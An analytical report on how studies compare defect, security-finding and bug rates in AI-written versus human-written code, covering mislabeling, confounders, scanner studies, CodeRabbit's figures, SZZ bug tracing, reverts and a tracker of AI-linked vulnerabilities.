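Classifiers trained on code can score very well. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes one that made only 601 mistakes on 100,000 samples, 91% of them in Python. But *AICD Bench* (2026) points out that most such tests use the same kinds of code as the training data, while real repositories contain code from unfamiliar models, in unfamiliar languages and for unfamiliar types of program. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) checks for false alarms more realistically, using 19,445 repository files from before 2022, when very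 little code was AI-written. The highest error rate was for the language Dart, where one version of the detector wrongly flagged 4.31% of 255 files.

When AI code is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can leave a lot of human code in the AI sample. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of AI files and 4% of human files, and AI wrote 100 of a project's 1,000 files. The classifier flags 95 AI files and 36 human files, so 27% of the flagged files are human-written. If AI had written half the project's files, 4% of the flagged files would be human-written.

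Classifiers can also make a defect comparison circular. If a classifier uses catch-all error handlers as one sign of AI code, it will put code with those handlers into the AI sample. A scanner that warns about such handlers will then report more problems in that sample, whoever wrote the code.

### How wrong labels change the ratio

Suppose AI code has 15 findings per KLOC and human code has 10, so the true ratio is 1.5. Suppose also that people wrote 13% of the lines in the AI sample, and AI wrote 30% of the lines in the human sample. The 13% matches the error rate in the functions that Mao and colleagues checked. The 30% is invented but close to Daniotti and colleagues' estimate of AI's share of new American Python functions in 2024.

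```
AI sample:       0.87 × 15 + 0.13 × 10 = 14.35 findings per KLOC
Human sample:    0.70 × 10 + 0.30 × 15 = 11.50 findings per KLOC
Observed ratio:  14.35 / 11.50 = 1.25
```

Labeling errors have halved the 50% excess. The observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error shares. Here that is 5 × (1 − 0.13 − 0.30) = 2.85, the gap between 14.35 and 11.50. Researchers who know both error shares can recover the true difference, but they usually don't know the share of AI code in the human sample.

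Wrong labels can also create a false trend. If unlabelled AI code grew from 30% to 60% of the human sample, the observed ratio would fall from 1.25 to 1.10. AI code would seem to be improving relative to human code even if the quality of neither had changed.

These calculations assume that mislabelled code is typical of its true group, which it may not be. Developers who turn off signatures might be experts who check every line, or they might be hiding careless work. If the unlabelled AI code in the first example had 25 findings per KLOC instead of 15, the human sample would have 14.5 and the ratio would be 0.99, so AI code would look slightly better than human code even though it was much worse.

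### Other differences between the samples

Even if all the code is correctly labeled as AI-written or human-written, a comparison can still be unfair because of confounders. These are other differences between the groups that affect the result, such as one group's code being written for harder tasks.

| Confounder | How it can distort the ratio | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | A new feature offers more chances for mistakes than a routine update | Compare features with features and fixes with fixes |
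| Size of change | Large changes have more room for faults and are harder to review | Compare changes of similar size |
| Language | Common mistakes and scanner rules differ | Report each language separately |
| Project's age and popularity | Standards differ, and popular projects have more users to find faults | Compare code within the same project |
| Author's experience | Beginners and experts may use AI to different extents | Compare the same person's work with and without AI |
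| Amount of review | Reviewers may remove more faults from one group | Compare code that had similar review, or measure faults before review |
| Time for faults to surface | Older code has given people longer to find its faults | Follow every change for the same number of days |

Some of these differences are large. New features made up 36% of the 790 Claude Code commits that Robbes and colleagues classified, compared with 17% of human commits in an earlier study. Routine chores made up 7% of the Claude Code commits and 31% of the human ones. In Robbes and colleagues' data, the median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines and the median human commit added 11. Mao and colleagues, however, found that commits with AI comments were smaller than human ones. Agent configuration files appeared in 26% of the youngest tenth of projects and 8% of the oldest tenth.

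Some remedies can remove part of the effect a study is trying to measure. If a model writes 40 lines for a job that a person does in 20, matching by size compares its code with human code for a bigger job. If reviewers skim AI changes because there are so many, the extra faults that get through are a real harm of using AI. Adjusting for review would help show how good the code was when first written, but it would exclude that harm from the result.

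### Matching within a project and using older code

Mao and colleagues addressed several confounders by matching each piece of AI code with up to two pieces of human code from the same repository, in the same language and from the nearest possible folder. The human code usually differed in length from the AI code by no more than 20%. It dated from before the repository's first visible AI commit, during a period when the project was near its final size and no longer changing quickly.

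Comparing AI and human code from the same repository keeps the project's standards and popularity roughly equal, but developers still choose which jobs to give to AI. If they hand over the easy ones, AI code will look better than it should. The two kinds of code also influence each other, since models copy patterns from nearby files, and this can narrow the gap. A team that openly uses AI for some commits probably also uses it for others without saying so, so supposedly human code from the same period may be mislabeled more often in these repositories than in other projects.

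Taking the human code from before a project's first AI commit reduces that problem but can't eliminate it, because autocomplete tools leave no trace. It also leaves out projects that used AI from the start, which may be common among some tools' users. Khosravani and Mockus examined 28 projects that used the agent OpenHands, and 19 had adopted it within 30 days of being created. A ratio based on matched code may not apply to such projects. Mao and colleagues found no suitable match for 14% of their AI functions and similar small units, or for 24% of their AI files.

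Older controls also mix the effect of AI with everything else that changed over time. Segal and colleagues measured how long published security advisories waited for GitHub's review. Those with traces of AI in their fixes waited 22 days on average, compared with 35 days for advisories from July 2022 to August 2025. Other advisories from the same months as the AI group waited 19 days, so the 13-day difference from the older group is not good evidence that AI shortened the wait. The 3-day difference between the groups from the same months could be chance.

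For defects, the direction of this bias depends on the measure. If researchers count bugs reported since the code was written, older human code will look worse because people have had longer to find them. If they scan only code that is still in use, older code may look better because people have already repaired or deleted the worst parts. It is therefore useful to compare against both older and same-period human code, since their biases differ and a ratio that stays similar with both is more credible.

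### Checklist for an AI-to-human ratio

1. How did the researchers identify AI code, and did they check a sample by hand?
2. How much of the "human" code might be unlabelled AI code?
3. Which tools, models and dates does the AI sample cover?
4. Are the tasks, languages, projects and authors similar in both groups?
5. Did both groups receive similar review and have the same time for faults to surface?
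6. How much AI code did the researchers drop because they could not match it?
7. Does the ratio stay similar with another denominator or another set of human code?

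## Scanner and reviewer findings in code submitted to real projects

Scans of committed code show what is left after people have rejected or repaired a model's worst drafts. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao et al.) matched 36,855 AI-written functions and similar small units, plus 7,471 whole files, with older human code from the same repositories, and scanned both groups with CodeQL. The AI-written code had 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of code, 26% fewer than the human code's 13.56.

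### What the alerts are about

The most common alerts in both groups were for stored values that are never used and code that can never run. Both have CWE numbers, but attackers can rarely exploit them. They made up 51.0% of the alerts in human code and 44.6% in AI code. If those shares apply to all the alerts, excluding these alerts lowers the rates to about 6.6 alerts per KLOC for human code and 5.6 for AI code, and shrinks the AI advantage from 26% to 16%. Projects tend to accumulate unused code as people change them, so part of the original gap may reflect the age of the human code.

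High-risk alerts were almost equally common in AI and human code, at 0.514 and 0.52 per 1,000 lines respectively. The results varied by programming language.

| | More in AI code | About the same | More in human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts per KLOC | C | C#, JavaScript | All others, including C++, Java and Python |
| High-risk alerts per KLOC | C, C#, JavaScript, Ruby | TypeScript | C++, Java, Python |

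In C, all three models tested by Improta and colleagues had more security findings per line than people, which agrees with Mao. Their per-function results appear to conflict with Mao's, because by that measure the models did best relative to people in C. The two studies do disagree about Python and Java, where Improta's models did worse than people. Mao and colleagues suggest that developers review and refine AI suggestions before committing them, which would narrow the gap. The two studies also used different scanners and mostly different models.

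The less common alerts differed between AI and human code. AI code had relatively more problems with error handling, and log injection was among its ten most common alert types, which fits the low scores on Veracode's test. Human code had relatively more resources, such as files, that the program opens and never releases, and more passwords and keys written directly into the code.

Mao and colleagues adapted their search for comments crediting AI from *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025). Schreiber and Tippe used such comments to collect 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript in February 2024, and about nine in ten credited ChatGPT. They warn that people who write these comments may more often be students, beginners or members of projects with strict documentation rules. Someone who labels a function they pasted from ChatGPT has also handled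 that function individually, but people may not do this with code from an agent. Mao's result is therefore better evidence about assistant-written code than about agent-written code.

The rate in Schreiber and Tippe's scan depends heavily on which alerts count. CodeQL reported something in 46.4% of files, but only 12.1% of the files they could analyse had a finding with a CWE number. Among files credited to ChatGPT, the share with such a finding was 16% in Python, 9% in JavaScript and 2.5% in TypeScript. They scanned no human code, so these differences could come from the scanner's rules or from the kinds of program written in each language. They also treated everything below the comment crediting an AI tool as AI-written. The median distance from that comment to a file's first security finding was 43 lines, so some findings may be in code that a person wrote.

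### Issues that AI commits add, remove and leave behind

Liu and colleagues scanned AI commits, including work by agents, and found that 9.1% introduced an issue. Most of these issues were code smells, and 4.7% were security issues. The commits also fixed slightly more code smells in existing code than they introduced (439,817 compared with 432,748). But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed, and more correctness issues than they removed.

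Most projects grow, and new code brings new issues whoever writes it, so a ratio of 1.5 doesn't show that AI is bad at security. Earlier research that Liu and colleagues cite found that technical debt in human projects also builds up mainly when people add code. The counting rules also favour fixes. An issue counts as introduced only if it appears on a line the commit changed, but it counts as fixed if it disappears for any reason, even because the code around it was deleted.

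Judging whether 1.5 is high requires a human baseline, which the October 2026 version of the paper still lacks. Liu and colleagues explain that developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so a comparison group of supposedly human commits would be unreliable. Their data therefore can't show whether AI commits introduce issues more often than human commits do, or whether those issues last longer.

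Many of the security issues are also uncertain. For example, 38% of the security issues are file paths built from variable parts, which are dangerous only if an outsider controls one of the parts, as in the earlier `read_note` example.

Liu and colleagues then checked the latest version of each project and found that 22.7% of the 464,900 issues they could track were still present.

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
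|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

If people removed issues at a steady pace, far fewer of the oldest ones would remain. The flat pattern suggests that most removals happen early and that issues missed at first tend to stay, although each age group comes from a different mix of projects and tools. Individual cases vary widely. Someone fixed the silent error handler in ArchiveBox within hours. In Firecrawl, a tool that collects web pages for AI systems, Devin used an undefined variable, and the bug lasted 42 days. Another Devin commit, from December 2024, requested a web page without a time limit, so the program could wait forever if the server never replied. That code was still there when Liu and colleagues checked.

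The 22.7% survival rate may understate how long a typical issue lasts. Liu and colleagues checked 99 issues by hand, and their published accuracy figures imply that 48 of them (48%) had survived, more than twice the overall rate. That gap is too large to be chance if the 99 were a simple random sample of all issues. Issues cluster heavily, averaging 17.5 in each commit that had any, so a few huge commits could pull the overall rate down if people later deleted or rewrote the files. Those issues would count as removed even if nobody had noticed them.

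### Large changes distort counts per pull request

A single change can also dominate a comparison between tools. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used SonarQube to scan 1,210 bug fixes that agents had proposed and Python projects had merged. SonarQube found new issues in 190 of them (15.7%), and 89% of those issues were code smells, almost exactly the share in Liu's data. Cursor's pull requests averaged 8.3 new issues each and Codex's averaged 0.5, but one Cursor pull request contributed 233 of that agent's 331 issues. Without it, Cursor's average would be 2.5.

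When Cynthia and colleagues divided the issues by the number of lines changed, the differences between agents were no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the agents are equally good, because the sample had only 40 pull requests from Cursor and 15 from Claude Code. It also had no human pull requests.

A widely quoted comparison with human code has the same weakness. For *Our new report* (2025), CodeRabbit examined 470 open-source pull requests with its own system for classifying issues. The 320 with signs of AI co-authorship averaged 10.83 issues each, and the 150 without such signs averaged 6.45. The headline that AI code creates "1.7x more problems" comes from these averages.

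CodeRabbit's public summary gives all its rates per pull request and mentions no adjustment for size. The company offers the full report, *State of the AI vs. Human Code Generation Report*, only to people who fill in a form. Size could easily affect the comparison. Jellyfish's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* reports that AI-assisted pull requests are 18% larger than others. In Robbes and colleagues' data, the median AI-assisted commit added 2.8 times as many lines as the median human one. The table shows what CodeRabbit's counts would mean at different sizes.

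| Size of AI pull requests relative to human ones | AI findings per line relative to human code |
|---|---|
| The same | 68% more |
| 18% larger, as Jellyfish reports | 42% more |
| 68% larger | The same |
| 2.8 times as large, like Robbes's median commits | 40% fewer |

CodeRabbit's figure can't show that AI writes worse code, but it is still relevant to workload, because a reviewer has to deal with every issue in a pull request regardless of the pull request's length.

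The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although CodeRabbit probably overstated the precision of its estimate. It used a Poisson model, which assumes that issues occur independently. Under that model, with an average of 10.83 issues, about one pull request in ten would have more than 15. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports that the 90th percentile was 26, so the issues must cluster. But even if the standard deviation in each group equaled its average, the 95% interval for the ratio would be about 1.4 to 2.0.

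### An automated reviewer's idea of a critical issue

CodeRabbit's severity ratings look too harsh to take literally. According to Help Net Security, they imply an average of 3.4 critical issues per AI pull request and 2.4 per human one. Few open-source projects would still work if the average human change added more than two critical defects.

The ratings don't support CodeRabbit's statement that severity "escalates" with AI. Critical and major findings made up 73% of the findings in AI pull requests and 77% in human ones. AI pull requests had a larger number of critical and major findings because they had more findings overall.

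Readability problems were over three times as common in AI pull requests as in human ones, and formatting problems were 2.66 times as common. A formatting tool can fix many of these automatically. Logic and correctness issues, which include bugs, were 75% more common in AI pull requests, and security issues were about 50% more common. Human pull requests had more spelling mistakes and slightly more code that was hard to test.

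A different reviewer would have produced different numbers. Copilot's reviewer averages about 5.1 comments per review and makes none in 29% of reviews, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026) found that programmers implemented 33% of 180,739 suggestions from AI reviewers. The other 67% weren't necessarily wrong, since people ignore good advice too. But programmers implemented critical suggestions least often, which suggests that the severity labels are unreliable.

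CodeRabbit sells the kind of review tool its summary recommends, so it benefits from a high count of problems in AI code. It used the same tool to review both the AI and the human code, which reduces this concern. The comparison would still be biased if the tool flagged habits typical of AI, such as generic names, more often than equally harmless habits typical of people.

### Security in agents' pull requests

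Security problems are much rarer in agents' ordinary work than in benchmarks designed to provoke them. *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) studied agents' pull requests that people accepted or rejected without discussion. Of these, 98.53% caused no net change in the number of security vulnerabilities a scanner found. Some of them may have removed one vulnerability and added another, so the share that added none could be lower. The pull requests' effect on security made no difference to whether people accepted them.

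Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, identified 1,293 security-related pull requests among 33,596 submitted by agents, about 4%. Most of them strengthened a project indirectly, for instance by adding tests or better error handling, instead of fixing a known vulnerability. Maintainers took longer to review them than other agent pull requests and merged a smaller share. This may reflect extra caution about security as much as the quality of the code.

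Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that security-related pull requests from AI agents repeatedly introduced injection flaws, path traversal (also called path manipulation) and inefficient regular expressions. Regular expressions are text-search patterns, and an attacker can sometimes freeze a program by sending text that a badly written pattern takes extremely long to process. Rabbi and Turzo also started with more than 33,000 agent pull requests but counted only 675 as security-related, about half as many as Siddiq and colleagues did. Any rate for "security pull requests" therefore depends heavily on how researchers define them.

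### Faults that programmers notice

Programmers complain about different faults from those that make up most scanner findings. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) collected problems that developers blamed on AI in 230 commit messages. They also collected 453 exchanges from shared ChatGPT conversations that revealed a mistake, and interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools. They sorted the problems into 87 types.

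In 39% of the cases, the code did the wrong thing, and in about another quarter, errors stopped the program from building or running. Only 12% concerned maintainability, which is the main concern of the code smells that dominate Liu's and Cynthia's scans. Developers care about maintainability (95% of those interviewed brought it up), but they are less likely to blame Copilot in a commit message for repetitive code than for a crash.

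Some of the faults would be almost impossible for a general-purpose scanner to find. In one project, Copilot sorted a poll's options alphabetically "for no reason", according to the developer. In another, it updated a security library's version number but made up the checksum used to verify the download, so the script would have rejected the correct file.

The taxonomy's eight main categories do not include security. Programmers notice a crash, but insecure code can work normally for years. Scanners and programmers therefore each miss many of the faults that the other finds.

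The taxonomy also helps explain why merged code looks better than models' raw output. Tufano and colleagues found 54 cases of a fundamentally wrong algorithm in the conversations but only seven in the commits, probably because programmers noticed such mistakes before committing the code. Defect rates can't be calculated from these counts because nobody knows how much trouble-free AI code the same developers used. The counts also don't show that people make fewer mistakes. Eight of the 20 people interviewed said many AI faults resemble human ones, although almost all had also seen faults they considered specific to AI.

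### How the two human comparisons can both be right

Only Mao's study and CodeRabbit's compare rates of findings in AI-written and human-written code from real projects, and they point in opposite directions.

| | Mao and colleagues | CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| AI code | Functions and files with a comment crediting AI | Pull requests with signs of AI co-authorship |
| Human code | Older code of similar length from the same projects | Pull requests without those signs |
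| What counted the issues | CodeQL | CodeRabbit's own issue categories |
| Unit | KLOC | Pull request |
| AI result relative to human | 26% fewer | 68% more |

The difference in units could explain the whole conflict. If AI code has 0.74 times as many faults per line, an AI pull request has 1.68 times as many faults as a human one when it is about 2.3 times as long:

```
0.74 × 2.27 = 1.68
```

That is a larger size difference than Jellyfish reports and a smaller one than Robbes and colleagues found between median commits.

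The results also differ because the studies counted different issues. CodeRabbit found its largest gap in readability, which includes issues such as naming that CodeQL mostly doesn't check. CodeQL's most common alerts were about unused code, where people did worse. The stage of the code matters too, because CodeRabbit reviewed pull requests, which people may still correct or reject, while Mao and colleagues scanned code that someone had already chosen to commit.

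Mao's comparison is stronger evidence on whether AI writes worse code than people do, because it matches project, language and length. Its main limitation is that most of the AI code came from chatbots such as ChatGPT, and much of it from older models. Liu's and Cynthia's studies cover agents, and a team that uses agents can learn from them which faults to look for, such as undefined names, calls with the wrong number of arguments and errors that the program silently ignores. Neither study has a human group, so the team can't learn whether its own programmers would have made fewer of these faults.

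## Tracing bugs, reverts and disclosed vulnerabilities to their author

Some studies start from a known defect, such as a bug that a programmer fixed or a vulnerability in a public database, and trace it back to the commit that caused it. If that commit carries an AI tool's signature, the defect is attributed to AI. Scanners, by contrast, report suspicious code whether or not it ever causes a problem.

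### From a fix back to its cause

The usual method is SZZ, which takes its name from the initials of Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. Imagine that Claude Code adds this function to a school's grading program in March:

```python
def average(scores):
    total = sum(scores)
    return total / 10
```

The function divides by ten however many scores there are. In May, a programmer corrects it in a commit with the message "Fix wrong average":

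```diff
-    return total / 10
+    return total / len(scores)
```

SZZ then works backwards:

1. Search the commit messages for words such as "fix" or "bug". This finds the May commit.
2. Take the lines that this commit deleted or replaced, here `return total / 10`.
3. Ask Git, the program that stores the project's history, which commit last changed that line. The answer is the March commit.

The March commit has Claude Code's signature, so the researchers attribute the bug to Claude Code.

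SZZ cannot trace bugs caused by missing code. The corrected function still crashes on an empty list, because it divides by zero. The fix adds a check above the last line and deletes nothing, so SZZ has no line to trace. Later tidying can also lead SZZ to the wrong author. If a colleague had renamed `total` in April, that commit would be the last to change the faulty line, and SZZ would attribute Claude Code's bug to the colleague. In the same way, it can attribute a human's bug to an agent that tidied the code. The first step also goes wrong when a commit with a message such as "Fix typo in comment" is mistaken for a bug fix, or when a real fix deletes harmless lines along with the faulty one.

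*AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case from Linux. The fix changed the driver for one type of disk controller. Tracing the lines it changed led to a commit that had only simplified how some functions call each other. The true cause was in a different file, a shared library whose event handling someone had rewritten four years earlier. Of the roughly 2,100 bug fixes in the paper's dataset, 14.7% deleted or replaced no lines, and in 13.1% the cause was not in the history of any file that the fix touched.

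### How often the tracing is right

Linux provides a good test of SZZ because, since October 2013, its developers have often named the commit that introduced a bug when fixing it. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, used these records and similar ones from other projects to compare the original SZZ with a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.5. They removed the names of the bug-introducing commits from the fixes before showing them to the agent. In the table, precision is the share of blamed commits that caused the bug, and recall is the share of commits that caused bugs that the method found.

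| Bug fixes from... | SZZ precision | SZZ recall | Agent precision | Agent recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 49% | 60% | 78% | 76% |
| Other C and C++ projects | 46% | 61% | 75% | 74% |
| Java projects on GitHub | 48% | 68% | 67% | 67% |
| Apache projects | 41% | 58% | 65% | 56% |
| Linux, September 2025 to January 2026 | 54% | 59% | 81% | 80% |

About half of the commits that SZZ identifies therefore did not introduce the bug. The agent is much more precise, and memorization can't explain its lead, since the fixes in the last row are newer than the model's training data. A simpler version of the agent cost 43% less and was more accurate. It picks out short pieces of text that the faulty change probably contained and searches the project's history for them.

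Lyu and colleagues found lower precision for the original SZZ, between 25% and 45%. Much of the difference probably comes from averaging. They pooled all the blamed commits, so a fix that leads to twenty wrong commits counts twenty times, while Risse and Böhme gave every fix equal weight. Lyu's own agent, which runs on the small model GPT-5-mini, reached a precision of 72% to 83% for about one cent per fix, but it found only 37% of the causes that were outside the history of the changed files. It was also overconfident. Of 50 errors that the researchers examined, the agent had labelled 40 as high-confidence.

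Errors in SZZ matter less for comparing AI with people than for finding the exact commit, because blaming the wrong human commit for a human bug still puts the bug in the right group. But random errors shrink a real difference between the groups, as does mislabeling commits as AI or human. Suppose AI wrote 20% of a project's commits, and each was twice as likely as a human one to cause a bug. AI would then cause 33% of the bugs. If SZZ blamed random commits for half of the bugs, AI's share of the blame would fall to about 27%, halfway between 33% and 20%, and AI commits would seem only 1.45 times as likely to cause a bug.

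Non-random errors could raise or lower the ratio. Nobody has published SZZ's accuracy separately for AI-written and human-written commits. Both of these tests used C, C++ and Java, although much of the research on AI-written code concerns Python.

### Reverted commits

A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one. By default, Git writes "Revert" in the commit message and identifies the commit being undone, so reverts are much easier to trace than bugs. Khosravani and Mockus compared three agents with people working in the same projects. Aider is an open-source agent that runs in a terminal. The last column gives their bug-tracing ratio, which the next part of this section explains.

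| Agent | Agent commits reverted | Human commits reverted | Agent commits with bug-fix words | Human commits with bug-fix words | Bug-tracing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 48.2% | 35.9% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 37.6% | 30.0% | 0.56 |

People reverted Claude Code's commits about a third less often than human commits, Aider's about 80% less often, and OpenHands' 34% more often. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands did worse because people often use it in new projects, where they experiment more. But the human commits came from the same projects, so this explains the difference only if the agent did more of the experimental work than people did.

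Commit size may explain more of the difference in revert rates. In a small sample, OpenHands' commits added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits. OpenHands had 34% more reverts per commit than humans, but dividing the revert rates by those medians gives it about 28% fewer reverts per line added.

A low revert rate suggests that few changes were so bad or unwelcome that someone removed them entirely, but it reveals little about ordinary bugs. Someone who finds a mistake in an agent's work can ask the agent to fix it, which creates a new commit rather than a revert, or delete the commit before sharing it, which leaves no public trace. Projects where nobody reads the agent's code will also have few reverts. People also revert sound code because a release is close or they no longer want the feature.

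The kind of work also differs. More than half of Claude Code's commit messages contained bug-fix words, compared with 42% of human ones, and people may be less likely to revert a small repair than a new feature. The revert rates are therefore no evidence that these agents' commits are unusually unstable, but they also don't prove that Claude Code makes a third fewer mistakes.

### Which commits come before a human bug fix

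Khosravani and Mockus used a simplified version of SZZ to calculate the bug-tracing ratio in the table. For each bug fix committed by a person, they looked up the previous commit to the same file, regardless of which lines it changed, and checked whether an agent wrote it. They then divided the agent's share of these previous commits by its share of all the project's commits. A ratio of 1 would mean that agent commits preceded bug fixes at the same rate as other commits. Across more than 60 million bug fixes, the three agents' ratios ranged from 0.33 to 0.56.

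Khosravani and Mockus read this as evidence that AI commits don't cause more bugs than human ones. But several features of the measure would push the ratio below 1 even if agents and people made mistakes equally often.

The measure's most important limitation is that it counts only fixes made by people. Suppose an agent wrote 400 of a project's 1,000 commits, and 15% of the agent's commits and 15% of people's commits cause a bug. The agent then causes 60 bugs and people cause 90. If programmers mostly ask the agent to fix its own bugs, it might fix 40 of those and ten of the human ones, leaving people to fix 20 agent bugs and 80 human bugs. Even with perfect tracing, the agent accounts for 20% of the bugs people fix and 40% of the commits, so the ratio is 0.5 even though both cause bugs at the same rate. The high share of bug-fix words in agents' commits suggests that this may be a problem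 in practice.

Linking a bug fix to the previous commit to the same file creates another problem. People tend to commit to the same file several times in a row, so the commit before a programmer's fix will often be their own, even when it has nothing to do with the bug. Agents and people may also work in different parts of a project. If an agent mainly edits the tests while people write the payment system, a human fix to the payment system will nearly always follow a human commit. A fairer comparison would use the agent's share of commits to the same file in the same weeks.

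Including commits from before a project adopted an agent also lowers the ratio, because bug fixes from that period cannot follow an agent's commit. If a project had 1,000 human commits before adoption and 1,000 commits afterwards, half of them by the agent, the agent's overall share is 25%. If one in ten human commits is a bug fix, there are 100 fixes before adoption and 50 after. By chance, half of the later 50 would follow an agent's commit. That is 25 of all 150 fixes, or 17%, which gives a ratio of 0.67. The analysis probably does include many fixes from before adoption. Claude Code, the most active of the three agents, had been available for only about eight months and appeared in 17,295 projects, too few to produce 60 million human bug fixes in that time.

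The agents' commits are also newer on average, so their bugs have had less time to surface.

Khosravani and Mockus checked their shortcut against ordinary line-by-line SZZ on 357 pairs of fixes and files. The two methods agreed in 99% of cases on whether an agent or a person wrote the earlier commit. But the shortcut traced only 2.0% of cases (about seven) to an agent, and SZZ traced 1.1% (about four). A method that attributed every commit to a person would have agreed with SZZ almost 99% of the time, so the check hardly tests whether the shortcut can identify bugs from agents. SZZ is also a doubtful standard, given its accuracy on Linux.

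The researchers call these ratios their weakest evidence on quality for another reason. Between 15% and 46% of the later commits were missing from the archive they searched, so the commit they treated as the previous one often wasn't. The ratios are consistent with agents causing fewer bugs than people, as many, or somewhat more.

### Bugs traced to merged pull requests

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared better-matched samples of merged pull requests from popular Python projects, 2,275 by five agents and 2,275 by people. They divided each project's history of agent use, from the first agent pull request to the last, into four equal periods and chose equal numbers of agent and human pull requests from each. They then used SZZ to find which pull requests had introduced a bug.

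In all four periods, the agents' pull requests were less likely to introduce a bug than the human ones. The differences were small. When two groups are the same size, the gap between their shares can't exceed Cramér's V, the published measure of effect size, so a V of 0.068 means a gap of at most 6.8 percentage points.

| Period of agent use | Largest possible gap in the agents' favour | p-value |
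|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 points | 0.560 |
| Second | 6.0 points | 0.110 |
| Third | 4.1 points | 0.175 |
| Fourth | 6.8 points | 0.021 |

Only the last gap is statistically significant by itself. But four results in the same direction are stronger evidence than any one of them, and combining their p-values gives about 0.004. That figure is somewhat too low because the calculation treats pull requests from the same project as independent.

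The two groups changed about the same number of lines, so size can't explain the result as it might explain CodeRabbit's. The type of work might explain it, because the agents' most common tasks were documentation, dependency updates and tests, and a documentation change can hardly introduce a bug. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues did not match the groups by task. Their version of SZZ also had a recall of 67% and a precision of only 39% in an earlier test by other researchers, so the true gap could be larger than the measured one or have another cause. The study is modest evidence that merged agent pull requests cause no more bugs than merged human ones in such projects, at least with the mix of work that people gave the agents.

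The share of the agents' changes that introduced bugs also fell over time. The drop between the second and third periods was statistically significant (p = 0.001) and was at most about 11 percentage points. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that reviewers learned to handle agents' code and that the agents improved.

A shorter time for bugs to surface is another likely cause. The researchers stopped collecting data on 20 November 2025 and did not adjust for how long each pull request had been in use. In a project that used an agent from 1 June to 1 November, a typical pull request from each period would have had this long to reveal a bug by the end of the data:

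| Period | Typical merge date | Days until 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 June | 153 |
| Second | 28 July | 115 |
| Third | 5 September | 76 |
| Fourth | 13 October | 38 |

A bug that takes three months to find would count in the first two periods and disappear from the last two.

The human pull requests can help test these explanations, because better models should lower the agents' share and leave the human share roughly unchanged. The effect sizes imply that both shares fell. Agents had the lower share in both the second and third periods, but the gap narrowed slightly between them, so the human share must have fallen at least as much as the agents' share. A drop in both groups points to the shorter observation time or to changes in the projects, and does not support better models as the cause.

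Observation time doesn't fully explain the fall either. It should have produced another fall between the third and fourth periods, when the remaining time halved in the example above, but the study found no significant change. Following every pull request for the same number of days would remove most of the doubt, as would the survival models that researchers use to study how long code lasts.

### Disclosed vulnerabilities with AI signatures

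The same backward tracing works for vulnerabilities. *Vibe Security Radar*, from Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab, lists publicly disclosed vulnerabilities that the lab has traced to AI-written code. The name refers to "vibe coding", which means having AI write software with little or no checking of the code. The researcher Hanqing Zhao says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that nobody had tracked these cases before.

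According to its methods page, Vibe Security Radar starts with public security advisories, which often link to a vulnerability's fix. A language model analyzes each fix to identify what was wrong and which files matter. The software then traces the changed lines in those files, as SZZ does, and checks the commits it finds for signatures from 40 AI tools. If a commit has a signature, the model assesses whether that commit caused the vulnerability or only touched the same file. The project drops the case if the model rates every AI commit as an unlikely cause.

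For example, one of the listed vulnerabilities was in OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people can reach through chat apps. Its owner could restrict access to approved users, but the code checked users' display names as well as their fixed ID numbers against the list of who was approved. Anyone could get in by changing their display name to an approved person's ID.

By 20 March 2026, the project had confirmed 74 AI-linked cases among 43,849 advisories published since May 2025, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* (2026). Four days later, Georgia Tech SSLab's dashboard showed 78 cases, 43 of them rated high or critical in severity, among 46,831 advisories. The project calls all these cases CVEs, although some have only a GitHub advisory number.

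The true number is almost certainly higher. The project found a fix for only 24% of the advisories and can't trace the rest. It also can't recognise AI code without a signature, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026) notes that suggestions from Copilot's autocomplete leave none. Many vulnerabilities are missing checks, and a fix that only adds a check leaves little existing code for line tracing to use.

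Zhao told The Register that OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, but the project could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 because most traces of AI are gone. From programs like this, he estimates that the real total across all software is five to ten times the confirmed one, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. The estimate is rough because a heavily AI-written program with most of those traces removed isn't typical of the software in the advisory databases.

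Some of the confirmed cases may also be wrong. According to the methods page, the judging model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, is small and may misclassify borderline cases. The dashboard lists GPT-5.4 as the verifier for the newest entries, which should help, but neither page gives an error rate. A few false cases would not change the conclusion that the list is far from complete.

The monthly count rose from two in August 2025 to six in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35. Its use was growing fast, and it signs its commits by default, so its mistakes are easier to trace than those of a tool that leaves no signature. The counts therefore don't show that its code was getting worse, or that it was worse than other tools' code.

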